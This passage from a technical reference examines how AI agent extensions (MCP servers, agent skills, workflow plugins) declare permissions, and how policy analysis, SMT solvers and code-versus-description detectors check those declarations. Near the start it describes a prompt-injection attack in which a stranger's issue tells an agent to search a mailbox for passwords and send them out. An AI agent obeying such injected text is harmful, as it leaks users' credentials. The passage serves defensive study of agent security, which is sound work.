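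Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Language models can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's, so an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an agent that has all three, as in the Invariant Labs demonstration. For example, a stranger could post an issue telling the agent to search the mailbox for passwords and send them to a certain address. The agent would need only the tools in the table, each used for its ordinary purpose. Model Context Protocol describes a similar demonstration, in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code.

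A validator that checks one manifest at a time cannot detect the combination. If a marketplace accepts even one extension of each kind, a user can install all three. Checks on single manifests could prevent this only if the marketplace banned one kind completely, such as every extension that can send anything, and few users would accept that ban.

Pandey and colleagues found that 628 of their 6,309 skills each had all three capabilities in a single skill. They inferred this from the skills' files and did not observe any of these skills leaking data. The count does not include combinations that arise when a user installs several skills.

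Software can do better by tracking the whole session. Parkinson and colleagues propose labeling each permission with the properties it involves: U for untrusted input, S for sensitive data and X for a channel that sends data out or changes something. The system records the labels of every permission the agent has held since the session began, and refuses any new permission that would put all three labels in that record. Labels stay in the record for the whole session, because what the agent has read stays in its context even after it gives up the permission to read more.

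Parkinson and colleagues would also raise the cost of each extra permission as the session gets closer to the limit. They multiply the cost by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the three labels already in Π, so the multiplier is 1.5 with one label present and 3 with two. They have not yet tested how well this works in practice, and it depends on correct labels. If a server's developer labels a tool as harmless when it reads private mail, the system will undercount the labels present in the session.

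### Drift

A declaration can become too broad without anyone editing it. This line in a workflow runs a plugin that another organisation publishes:

```yaml
uses: example-org/label-issues@v2
```

`v2` is a tag, which the publisher can move to different code at any time. A developer may review and approve the plugin in March and be running different code in April with the same permissions. The validator returns the same result in both months because the line has not changed.

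Koishybayev and colleagues counted 601,338 references to third-party plugins of this kind. Nearly 79% used a tag and 20% used a branch name, both of which can later point to different code. Only about 1% used a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code. Even a hash is not a complete safeguard, because the plugin may load other code by tag. The researchers demonstrated this and reported it to GitHub. Agent skills have the same weakness. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, almost every skill that declares dependencies leaves at least one unpinned.

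UAAPS allows a package to request a range of versions of a dependency, such as `^1.2.0`, which covers later releases before version 2. Its lock file records a hash of the dependency, and an installation in "frozen" mode fails if the hash does not match. This check can detect drift because it reads the dependency as well as the manifest.

Pinned dependencies don't receive security fixes automatically, so a team that pins them needs someone to review and install updates. Koishybayev and colleagues found that 17.9% of repositories used at least one outdated plugin version that lacked a security fix.

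### Errors and warnings

UAAPS requires tools to warn about an unrestricted shell, very broad write access or access to any internet host, but these warnings do not block installation. A shell counts as unrestricted if the package does not list the programs it may run. UAAPS also requires a warning if the permissions field is missing or if the package may use unencrypted HTTP. Tools must show the warnings both when a developer validates a package and when a user installs it.

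These rules would catch an unrestricted shell like the one in version D, and asterisks like those in version B if a developer used them for internet hosts. They don't address misspelled restrictions, missing words for credentials or combinations of packages. A developer can also remove a warning while keeping most of the authority that caused it. Listing `python` as the only permitted program removes the shell warning, but Python can read files, contact other machines and start other programs.

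Warnings avoid the drawbacks of banning shells outright, but they protect only users who read them and are prepared to refuse. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but someone who approves that often is unlikely to catch the rare bad request reliably. When a script installs the package, there may be no one to read the warnings. UAAPS partly addresses this by requiring tools to include the warnings in their machine-readable output, so an organisation's own software can read them and refuse a package before the installer runs.

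GitHub Agentic Workflows is stricter. Its compiler runs in strict mode by default and stops with an error if a workflow allows network access to `*` or requests `contents: write`, the permission to change code. According to GitHub, the trigger `pull_request_target`, which can let a stranger's code run with access to the repository's secrets, causes an error in strict mode and only a warning outside it. Developers can turn strict mode off, but a workflow compiled that way produces an error if it runs on a public repository.

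An error is reasonable for `contents: write` because GitHub provides another way to do the work. The agent writes a structured request, such as for a new issue or pull request, and a separate job with its own permissions creates it. The developer loses little by complying, and the protection does not depend on anyone reading a warning. Where no narrower option exists, as when an application can only request the `repo` scope, an error would block legitimate work or encourage developers to turn off the check. A warning is probably the best a validator can offer in those cases.

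## Calculating what a declaration permits

The asterisks in Version B let the agent delete files in every repository the account can reach. A person can see this by reading the manifest, and software can work it out too if its programmers encode what each field means as well as which values it allows. The simplest such checks look at one field at a time.

### Deny rules at installation

The command-line tool for the Agent Extension Manifest, called agentsec, runs such a check when a user installs an extension. The organisation writes a policy file listing the permissions it refuses:

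```json
{
  "mode": "enforce",
  "deny": { "permissions": { "process": { "allow_shell": true } } }
}
```

According to agentsec's *Policy File Schema*, the tool compares each deny rule with the corresponding field of the manifest and collects the matches. In `enforce` mode, a single match stops the installation, while in `warn` mode the tool prints the matches and continues. In an example from agentsec's *Writing Policy*, an extension that declares shell access matches a deny rule, and the installation fails with the line `denied: process.allow_shell=true`.

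The tool also rejects any policy file with an unknown field, so an administrator who types `mdoe` for `mode` gets an error. This prevents a misspelled restriction from silently disappearing, which happened to `block_tools` in the four-field format. A policy file can still omit `deny`, in which case the policy denies nothing.

Deny rules suit permissions that are either on or off. The documented rules cover shell commands, starting other processes and contacting raw IP addresses, and there is no rule for file patterns or domain names. agentsec's *Declaring Permissions* describes a build tool that may read every file, write to two output folders, run shell commands and start other processes. The ready-made "strict" and "enterprise" policies both refuse it because it may run shell commands. If its developer removed that permission and kept the others, both policies would accept the tool. It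 could still read every file, and one of the processes it starts could be a shell. An administrator could add a rule against starting processes, but could not write one against reading every file.

Checking a rule about files would require comparing the sets of files that patterns cover, not just comparing values. Suppose an organisation allows writing only inside `build/` and `dist/`. Its software should accept a manifest with the write pattern `build/reports/*` and refuse one with `**`, although neither pattern appears in the rule.

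### The containment test

Policy analysis compares a whole declaration d with a reference policy r that marks the limit of what is acceptable. It translates each into its footprint, the set of operations it permits, and tests whether A(d) ⊆ A(r). If the test succeeds, r permits every operation that d permits. If it fails, d permits at least one operation that r does not, and a good tool reports such an operation as a counterexample.

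If a manifest lists tools and repositories, multiplying the number of tools by the number of repositories gives the number of tool-repository pairs it permits. In an example with round numbers, a server has 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and an account can reach 25 repositories. Version C now lists all 40 tools and all 25 repositories by name. The reference policy names the 24 read-only tools and permits them in any of the 25 repositories, which makes 600 pairs.

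| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs permitted | 2 × 1 = 2 | 40 × 25 = 1,000 | 40 × 25 = 1,000 |
| Pairs outside the reference policy | 0 | 16 × 25 = 400 | 16 × 25 = 400 |
| Contained in the reference policy | Yes | No | No |
| Pairs permitted once the server gains a tool | 2 | 41 × 25 = 1,025 | 1,000 |

The schema that banned asterisks rejected version B but accepted version C. The containment test rejects both, and `delete_file` on example-org/payroll is a counterexample for each.

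These figures count only tools that exist. If the analysis allows a tool's name to be any text, version B is broader than version C from the start, because an asterisk also matches names that nobody has used yet. Both results are useful, but a reviewer needs to know which one the software calculated.

Two declarations can also be incomparable. A manifest that permits only `delete_file` on example-org/website has a smaller footprint than version A, but neither contains the other.

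A program can check 1,000 pairs one by one. It can't do this for a policy with a condition on a file name or a refund amount, because the number of possible requests is enormous or infinite.

### Solvers for cloud permissions

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool Amazon built to work out what its cloud customers' access policies permit. An AWS policy consists of statements, each allowing or denying certain actions on certain resources by certain principals, sometimes under conditions. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Zelkova uses this rule to translate a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy permits.

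To test whether policy Y permits everything that policy X does, Zelkova passes the formula "X and not Y" to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver looks for values that make a formula true, and it can handle formulas about text and numbers. If it proves that no such values exist, Y permits every request that X permits. This method doesn't require listing the possible requests.

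Backes and colleagues work through an example with the files of a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, then denies students the answers. Writing p for the principal and f for the file:

- X = (p = students ∧ f = exam) ∨ (p = assistants ∧ (f = exam ∨ f = answers))
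- Y = (f is in the course folder) ∧ ¬(p = students ∧ f = answers)

Every request that satisfies X concerns a file in the folder, and none is a student reading the answers, so "X and not Y" has no solution and X is contained in Y. The reverse test, "Y and not X", does have a solution. A stranger reading the answers satisfies Y, which denies them only to students, but does not satisfy X. Y was presumably meant to protect the answers, but it lets everyone except students read them.

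A simple search for asterisks would flag policy Y, but it would not distinguish between another pair of policies in the same work, which control who may send messages to a queue. Both let any principal send a message on the condition that it comes from one named source. The second policy adds the prefix `ForAllValues` to the condition, which makes the condition true when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages by leaving the source out. Zelkova correctly classifies only the second policy as open to the world.

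The reference policy has to permit everything the rule doesn't restrict. Suppose the university wants files to be readable only from its own network. If the reference policy permitted only those reads, a policy that allowed uploads would fail the check, even though the rule doesn't concern uploads. Backes and colleagues therefore add a second statement that permits every other action from anywhere, so the only possible counterexample is a read from outside the network.

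A successful test covers all requests, provided that the formula represents the policy language correctly and the solver works correctly. Zelkova can also return "unknown", either because the policy contains something it can't handle or because the solver ran out of time. An organisation that wants a guarantee has to treat "unknown" as a failure. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds.

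Most people who benefit from these tests never write a formula. AWS's storage console uses Zelkova to label each storage area as public or not public, and another service repeats Zelkova's checks whenever someone changes a policy. The label required a precise definition of "public". *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS extracts from a policy the accounts, networks and users it trusts, and calls the policy public if it grants access beyond that small set. Ranges of IP addresses fit this definition badly, because an ordinary office network can look like a large number of separate trusted parties. AWS therefore counts the addresses and compares the total with a threshold.

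### Proofs about Cedar policies

Cedar's developers designed the language to support this kind of analysis. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* demonstrates a policy-comparison tool on a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets people view their own photos and any PNG or JPEG photo that is not private. A developer splits it into three shorter policies, one for owners, one for image files and one that forbids access to private photos. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because the prohibition also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. After the developer moves the privacy condition into the policy for image files, the tool finds the new set equivalent to the original policy.

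A bug in the translation from policies to formulas would undermine every such result. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, therefore built a translator in Lean, the language for machine-checked proofs, and used it to verify five analyses from an internal AWS service:

- whether a set of policies denies every request
- whether it allows every request
- whether a second set allows everything the first does, which is the containment test
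- whether two sets allow the same requests
- whether two sets have no allowed request in common

Each analysis is *sound*, meaning that a property holds whenever the analysis reports that it does, and *complete*, meaning that every violation it reports is real and comes with a request as a counterexample. Torlak describes Zelkova as sound but not complete. During development, the proofs also revealed subtle mistakes in how the translator simplified formulas.

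These guarantees hold only if the solver is correct, which Torlak assumes because it has not been proved. The application's data must also be well formed, meaning that every user or object a policy mentions exists and that no group contains itself through a chain of other groups. The proofs apply to the Lean version, but in production AWS runs a translation into Rust, a faster language. Daily tests comparing the two on random inputs provide good evidence, but not proof, that they agree.

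Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers. The median question took under 40 milliseconds to solve. The tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications, all of them policies that were redundant or that another policy made pointless. This is a modest finding, but examples written by the language's own developers probably contain fewer errors than other policies do.

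### Agent policies written by a model

AWS applies Cedar's analysis to agents through the policy service described earlier. An administrator can describe in English which tools an agent may call and under what conditions, and a language model translates the description into Cedar policies. Once the policies pass the schema check, the service analyzes them for logical faults, and any it finds are used to correct the translation. AWS claims that this loop significantly improves the policies' accuracy but gives no figure.

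The analysis can find conditions that nobody could meet. In one example, a policy permits refunds for a customer whose tier is both gold and platinum, where the author meant "or". It can also find conflicts between policies that make sense alone, such as one that permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another that forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so no gold customer can get a refund under the first policy.

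The comparison tool can also assess an edit to a policy. In an AWS example, a policy gives a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. Someone then limits that exception to orders of more than 200 items. The exception now excludes fewer orders, although the added condition makes it look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, for example, now qualifies for the discount. The tool reports that the new policies are more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds.

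The service can also use the policies to hide tools. When an agent asks the gateway for a list of tools, the gateway works out which ones the current policies would always deny and leaves them out.

The check for excessive breadth is much weaker than a containment test against a chosen limit. AWS says it identifies "overly permissive" policies, and the published examples are policies that always allow some action, such as the discount for orders above or below 100 items. The check would miss a policy that allowed the discount on every order of two or more items, because that policy does not always allow it. It would also miss a translation error that turned a refund limit of $500 into $5,000. Catching that error would require a comparison with a separate policy containing the correct limit, and the administrator's English sentence is not such a policy.

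### Counting permitted requests

A containment test shows which of two policies is broader but not how much broader. In *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (2022), Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues measure the difference by counting requests. They translate a policy into a formula, much as Zelkova does, then use a program called a model counter to calculate how many different requests make the formula true. Dividing that count by the number of possible requests gives the probability that the policy allows a request chosen at random. To compare two policies, they count the requests that one allows and the other does not. For version B and the reference policy above, that count is 400.

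One example is a simplified model of the permissions behind a data breach at the bank Capital One, where an attacker took over a role that could list and read the contents of every storage area. A second version of the policy limits the role to one storage area, and a third limits it to two files. The first permits reading 2.50 × 10³⁶ more resources than the second, and the second permits 1.05 × 10²⁰ more than the third.

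The order of the three is informative, but the size of the numbers depends mostly on an assumption about resource names. Eiers and colleagues allow any name of up to 20 characters, drawn from 66 letters, digits and punctuation marks. Allowing 21 characters would make the first figure about 66 times as large, even if no new files had been created. They point out that an organisation can give the tool its actual list of resources, so that the count covers only those that exist.

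Counting can reveal a single careless entry. In a policy that a user posted on an AWS forum, a condition listed three user identifiers, one of them ending in an asterisk. The tool counted 8.39 × 10¹⁰ permitted identifiers with that entry and two without it.

But the count is a poor guide to danger, as another of their examples shows. In December 2021, AWS changed a policy used by its own support systems and accidentally included the action that reads the contents of customers' stored files. A bot published the change, several people objected, and AWS removed the action.

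| Version of the support policy | Actions | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With the file-reading action | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| After the correction | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Eiers and colleagues say the file-reading action raises permissiveness by almost an order of magnitude, but by their own figures it adds about 25%. The corrected policy still permits more than 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original. Someone who watched only the total would therefore have seen mostly the vast increase that AWS intended, with the action that alarmed people adding comparatively little.

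The same thing happens with the issue summariser. A manifest with the 24 read-only tools in 25 repositories permits 600 pairs, and one with only `delete_file` on example-org/website permits one. The second is 600 times narrower by count, but many owners of that website would rather install the first. The software could weight each operation by the harm it can do, but someone would have to choose the weights. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (2023) uses the count as a target instead. Its method narrows a policy step by step, given an upper limit on the count and a list of requests that must still succeed, which protects useful permissions.

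### Permissions that change as the agent works

All these calculations assume a fixed policy, but some operations change who may do what. For example, the `repo` scope lets an agent invite collaborators to a repository. The invitation gives another person access, but the agent's footprint doesn't include that person's later actions.

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied the general problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give someone else the right to read it, or by creating new users or files. The *safety question* is whether some sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

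Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that whether a right can leak is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for every system of this kind. Their proof constructs commands that imitate an arbitrary computer program step by step, so that the right leaks exactly when that program halts. A method that always detected leaks could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 to be impossible. However, they also showed that the question is decidable if each command makes only one elementary change to the table.

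Policy analysis avoids the problem by determining only what one fixed policy permits. A reviewer can keep the result valid for longer by excluding every operation that changes permissions, such as inviting a collaborator or editing a workflow, from the reference policy. If the containment test then succeeds, the agent can't expand its own permissions through the operations the policy allows, although a person or the server's developer still can.

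The language has to be limited even for a fixed policy. If permission rules could be ordinary Python programs, no tool could determine for every pair whether they allow the same requests. Cedar therefore has no loops and cannot store information between requests. Torlak notes that Cedar policies translate into a kind of formula that solvers can always decide in principle.

The tradeoff is that a Cedar policy evaluates one request at a time. A policy that caps each refund at $500 permits a hundred refunds of $499, unless the application keeps a running total and supplies it with each request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named aggregation bounds, which limit totals across requests, and run-time enforcement as the main unsolved problems.

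AWS has since added a second policy language for agents, Dogwood. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes policies that can restrict an agent's actions over time and call another service to judge the meaning of free text. Torlak's proofs are about Cedar and do not automatically apply to Dogwood. A rule that depends on another service's judgment of a text would also be hard to turn into a formula, because the policy alone does not determine the answer.

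### Choosing the reference policy

A containment proof is useful only if the reference policy is sound. A solver could prove in milliseconds that version C is contained in version B, but that would be no reason to consider version C safe. An organisation whose reference policy bans only shell access would accept all three versions of the manifest. Eiers and colleagues similarly note that when a test fails, the mistake may be in the reference policy rather than the policy under review.

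Few people can write a good reference policy in a formal language. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes how AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, a service built on Zelkova, instead works out what a policy allows, summarises this in a short list of findings, and asks the customer which of them are intended. For version B, the findings might include "can delete files in example-org/payroll". The user doesn't need to have thought of the payroll repository beforehand, but does have to recognise that an agent for summarising a website's issues shouldn't be able to delete files there.

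## Checking a declaration against the code

Schema validation and policy analysis cannot establish whether the `"shell": false` in version A is true, because neither examines the agent's code. A reviewer has to compare the declaration with the code.

Researchers have checked declarations against code for thousands of MCP servers and skills. They define "declaration" and "mismatch" differently, so the mismatch rates they report range from 11% of tools to 91% of skills.

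### A definition of accuracy

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, treat a tool as a pair: a description and the code that runs when a model calls the tool. They count the tool's name and input schema as part of the description, because the model sees those too. On each side they distinguish functionality, written Φ, which is the job the tool does, from effects, written Ψ, which are the changes it makes to its surroundings. A tool is inconsistent if

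(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

In words, a tool is inconsistent if it does a different job from the one in its description, or if it has an effect that the description leaves out. Functionality has to match exactly, so a tool is inconsistent if its description includes a feature missing from the code. Disclosing an effect that the code never has, such as writing to disk, doesn't make the tool inconsistent, because the code's effects only have to be among those disclosed. This second condition is a containment test like the ones in the previous section, with the code's effects in place of a manifest's footprint.

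The paper's opening example is a weather tool whose code also saves the city the user asked about, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may only have wanted to improve later recommendations, but nothing in the description tells the user or the model that the tool keeps a history. The definition does not depend on intent, so it covers outdated descriptions as well as deceptive ones.

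Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven types and illustrate them all with a file search. The first four concern functionality and the other three concern effects.

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
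| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | Gives every user of the machine full access to the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

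The types overlap. The cloud search in the first row presumably sends the file's name to a remote service, so it could also count as data leakage. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and count each tool under its main type. The ambiguous description is harder to fit into the formula because it is too vague to be true or false, and there is no single Φ_claim to compare with the code. Their definition also leaves out MCP annotations, so a tool counts as having an undeclared effect if its developer discloses a write only by setting the destructive hint.

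### How the detector works

Shi and colleagues built a detector called DCIChecker, which works in four steps:

1. It finds the tools in a Python project and records each one's description and the function that runs first. From that function it follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and collects their code. It also lists calls that may affect the outside world, such as network requests and file deletions. If an argument has a fixed value, such as a web address, the list includes it. Otherwise the list has a placeholder.
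2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the description, the collected code and the seven types. The prompt tells it to look for pairs in which the two are consistent.
3. The same model receives the same material with a prompt to look for inconsistencies.
4. If both answers have the same label, the detector accepts it. If they differ, even just on the type of inconsistency, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the two explanations against the code and disregard trivial complaints.

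The detector queries its model twice because the answer depends on how the question is framed. Shi and colleagues measured this effect on 400 real pairs. In the table, precision is the share of the detector's warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of real inconsistencies that it found.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt seeking consistency | 96% | 47% |
| Prompt seeking inconsistency | 79% | 100% |
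| Both prompts, with arbitration | 96% | 97% |

Changing only the direction of the prompt more than doubled the share of inconsistencies the model found. The arbitration step was necessary for 153 of the 400 pairs because the first two answers differed.

No prompt can make up for code that the first step didn't collect. Three levels of calls seem to be enough for most tools, since about 85% of the 9,975 tools in one count had no calls to project functions beyond the second level. But the detector doesn't read the code of outside libraries, which receive 43% of the calls made at the third level. It also skips modules that Shi and colleagues consider harmless, including `pickle`, a Python module that can run code hidden in a file it loads.

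### Results on 2,214 servers

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of these, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 description-code pairs to compare. The detector flagged 1,907 of them (11.2%) as inconsistent. The inconsistent tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total, and 183 of those servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

Shi and colleagues' headline figure is 9.93%, but they divide by all 19,200 tools, which counts a tool with no description as having passed. In total, 4,077 tools, or 21%, have either an inaccurate description or none. Many of the missing descriptions are probably accidental. The Python toolkit for MCP can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, and a programmer who doesn't know this may leave the comment out.

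Overclaimed functionality was the most common type, at 35% of cases. An overclaiming tool does less than its description says, which usually causes a failed task rather than a security problem. But sometimes the missing feature is a safeguard. One tool for placing orders on an exchange is described as asking the user for approval first, but its code places the order immediately. Another is described as running database queries "safely", but its code runs any command it receives and saves the changes.

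Undeclared effects made up a quarter of the cases. One tool is described as repeating a message, but it adds a secret key from the environment to its reply. Another is supposed to convert PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside service.

### How many inconsistencies the detector misses

The 97% recall is probably too high for the whole collection because of how Shi and colleagues chose the 400 test pairs. They took 200 pairs the detector had labeled inconsistent and 200 it had labeled consistent. Two of the researchers checked every pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. They found eight false alarms in the first group and five missed inconsistencies in the second. Within the test set, the detector therefore found 192 of 197 inconsistencies, or 97%.

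In the full collection, the pairs judged consistent outnumber the others by about eight to one. A test set that gives both groups equal weight makes the misses look much rarer than they are. Scaling each group back up to its real size gives a different result:

- Of the 1,907 pairs judged inconsistent, 192 in 200 really are, which makes about 1,831 found.
- Of the 15,123 pairs judged consistent, 5 in 200 are not, which makes about 378 missed.
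- Recall is then 1,831 / (1,831 + 378), or about 83%.

This estimate rests on only five cases, so it is uncertain. A standard 95% interval for the miss rate is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which corresponds to recall between 68% and 94%. The central estimate implies that about 13% of the 17,030 pairs are inconsistent, rather than 11%.

The same correction has a greater effect on the prompt for finding inconsistencies. On its own, this prompt flagged 250 of the 400 test pairs, 53 of them wrongly. The full detector made eight false alarms, so it must have classified at least 45 of those 53 pairs as consistent. Scaled up to the whole collection, the prompt would produce at least 3,400 false alarms, compared with about 2,200 real inconsistencies, and its precision would fall from 79% to below 40%. A marketplace that used this prompt alone would miss very few inconsistencies, but its staff would have to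 dismiss about three false alarms for every two real problems.

The test set also favours DCIChecker over its competitors. DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 inconsistencies, while the researchers' own version of an earlier detector, MCPDiff, found 90, and two general-purpose code scanners found 34 and 5. But nearly all of the 197 were in the test set because DCIChecker had flagged them. An inconsistency that only MCPDiff could detect had little chance of being included.

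### Tool lists in agent skills

Pandey and colleagues made a similar comparison for skills, but they checked the `allowed-tools` list rather than the description. Software could read the frontmatter of 6,061 of their 6,309 skills. Only 770 of those, or 13%, list any tools, so the rest have no list to check.

Each of the 770 lists was compared with the capabilities that a language model had found in the skill's files. The comparison covered five classes of capability that both the lists and the model's findings can express, including running shell commands, contacting the network and reading files.

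| Result | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Omits at least one class found in the files | 300 | 39% |
| Lists at least one class not found in the files | 147 | 19% |
| Does both | 157 | 20% |
| Matches | 166 | 22% |

In total, 457 lists (59%) are under-declared and 304 (39%) are over-declared; 157 are both. Authors tend to omit shell and network access and to list file reading unnecessarily. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to the format's vocabulary rather than to the authors. They think people over-request capabilities they can name concretely, such as reading a file, and overlook less specific ones, such as using a shell.

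Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because both marketplaces in the study use the same format, yet 88% of the lists on ClawHub are under-declared, compared with 31% on skillsmp. The marketplaces may host different kinds of skill. A few prolific publishers who reuse a template could also shift the figures, since one publisher contributed 266 of the 6,309 skills.

All of these figures depend on labels produced by two models, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read 5,791 of the skills, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the other 518. The researchers have not released the instructions they gave the models, and they acknowledge that they had no outside source of correct labels. Three of the five researchers work at Metano Labs, which owns the scanner.

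The study's checks on the scanner mostly concerned its verdicts on whether skills are malicious. Rescanning 89 skills gave the same verdict 84% of the time. Human reviewers read 140 skills in full to look for threats the scanner had missed, and found none. Neither check measures how often the model was wrong about a skill's capabilities, which is what the figure of 457 depends on. The study is reasonable evidence that lists and files often disagree, but its exact percentages are less reliable.

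### Why Android apps erred in the other direction

Fifteen years earlier, Felt, Chin and colleagues asked the same question about phone apps in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011). Android developers had to list the permissions an app needed, and users saw the list before installing the app. Google's documentation named the required permissions for only 78 of the system's functions, so the researchers ran automated tests on Android itself, recorded every permission check, and found 1,259 functions that trigger one. Their tool, Stowaway, lists the functions an app calls, works out the largest set of permissions the app could need, and compares this set with what the developer requested.

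About a third of the 940 apps requested permissions they didn't need. Among the over-privileged apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues checked 42 of Stowaway's warnings by hand and found that three were wrong. They did not measure how many unnecessary permissions it missed.

Most of the explainable errors came from developers' confusion. For example, 81% of the apps that needlessly requested the camera permission opened the phone's own camera app to take a picture, which requires no permission. Other developers had copied bad advice from message boards or left in a permission they had used only for testing. Developers also had an incentive to request too many permissions, since an update that requested new ones would not install automatically.

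Pandey and colleagues attribute the reversal to enforcement. Android checks permissions in a part of the system that apps can't alter. If a developer omits a permission that the app needs, the call fails, and the developer will probably notice during testing and add it. An unnecessary permission causes no failure, so testing removes most under-declarations before release but leaves the over-declarations. A skill that omits the shell from its list still works, because the list restricts nothing and the user just gets a confirmation prompt. Its author therefore has no comparable reason to correct the list.

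The explanation is convincing, but the contrast is smaller than it first appears. Felt and colleagues looked only for excess permissions, because an Android app generally can't use a permission it hasn't requested. And 39% of the skill lists are over-declared too, slightly more than the third of Android apps. The methods differ too much for a close comparison, but skill authors still seem to request too much. They also under-declare, which was difficult on Android.

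### Whether "under-declared" is fair

In the Agent Skills format, `allowed-tools` lists only pre-approved tools and doesn't have to cover everything the skill can do. Suppose a skill declares `allowed-tools: Read`, and its instructions tell the agent to run a shell script. The agent may then read files without asking, but the user should confirm each shell command, a cautious choice that many security reviewers would recommend. By Pandey and colleagues' measure, however, this list is under-declared.

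The label is still accurate in the sense this reference uses, because the list omits some of what the skill's files can do. Anyone who reads the list as a complete inventory will be misled, and a marketplace that displayed it under the heading "permissions" would deserve criticism. But the figure of 457 doesn't show how many authors were careless or dishonest.

For a list of pre-approvals, the 304 over-declared skills matter more. Pandey and colleagues point out that an unnecessary entry removes a confirmation prompt, while an omission leaves it in place. Some of the 304 may also be false alarms. Many of the extra entries are for reading files, and an agent may need to read a skill's own reference documents. A model searching for risky capabilities might not count that need.

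In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) takes the opposite view and considers under-declaring the more dangerous error. He treats the manifest as the outer limit of what a skill may do, so any behaviour outside it is a violation. He considers over-declaring acceptable because an operator can later compare the manifest with the log and see what went unused. Over-declaring is the worse error when the declaration is a list of pre-approvals, so a reviewer has to know whether a declaration sets a limit or grants approval before deciding which mismatches to worry about.

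*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) gets around the objection by counting a capability as declared if the skill's description or any structured field mentions it. The researchers, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared these declarations with the code and instructions of 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry, using a list of 29 capabilities. They report at least one mismatch in 80% of skills, after counting skills with the same name once and leaving out mismatches that their clustering software could not group with others. Without these exclusions, the figure is 91%.

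Of the 250,706 mismatches, 54% were capabilities that the skill's author had not declared, so under-declaration is not limited to the pre-approval field. The other 46% were declared capabilities that the skill didn't appear to use. Wu and colleagues think skill authors copy some of these declarations from templates.

Their standard is strict, though, because a one-sentence description will rarely cover every item on a list of 29. A skill that "tidies your notes" must read and write files, but whether that description declares file access depends on how a model interprets it. For 14% of the capability mismatches, the software inferred the capability without finding a specific place in the skill's files that showed it. DCIChecker's model, in contrast, is instructed to ignore trivial differences. This difference in strictness probably explains much of the gap between 11% of tools and 91% of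 skills, so the figures don't show that skills are eight times less accurate than MCP tools.

Wu and colleagues also used rules and a model to sort mismatches by cause, and attributed 81% to oversight and 19% to malicious intent. Code and text are weak evidence of what an author intended, so these shares are less certain than the mismatches themselves.

### What code analysis cannot decide

Better software would reduce these errors but could not remove them all. Consider a script with two lines:

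```python
calculate()          # any computation at all
os.system("date")    # starts a shell
```

Suppose `calculate` only does arithmetic and may run forever. The script opens a shell if and only if the calculation finishes. A program that could always tell whether a script opens a shell could therefore tell whether any calculation finishes, which is Turing's halting problem again. Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1951. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how its text is written, and only some programs have it, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

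Rice's theorem still allows a tool to give correct answers about most scripts, and it allows one that makes errors in only one direction. Metere chooses a tool that errs only by reporting too many effects. For each script p, with actual effects E(p), the analysis calculates a set Ê(p) that is certain to contain them. It accepts the script only if Ê(p) lies within D, the set of effects that the manifest declares. Since E(p) ⊆ Ê(p) ⊆ D, an accepted script cannot have an undeclared effect, provided the analysis of the programming language is correct.

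The price is that some honest developers will fail the check. This line looks up a function by name and runs it:

```python
getattr(os, action)(path)
```

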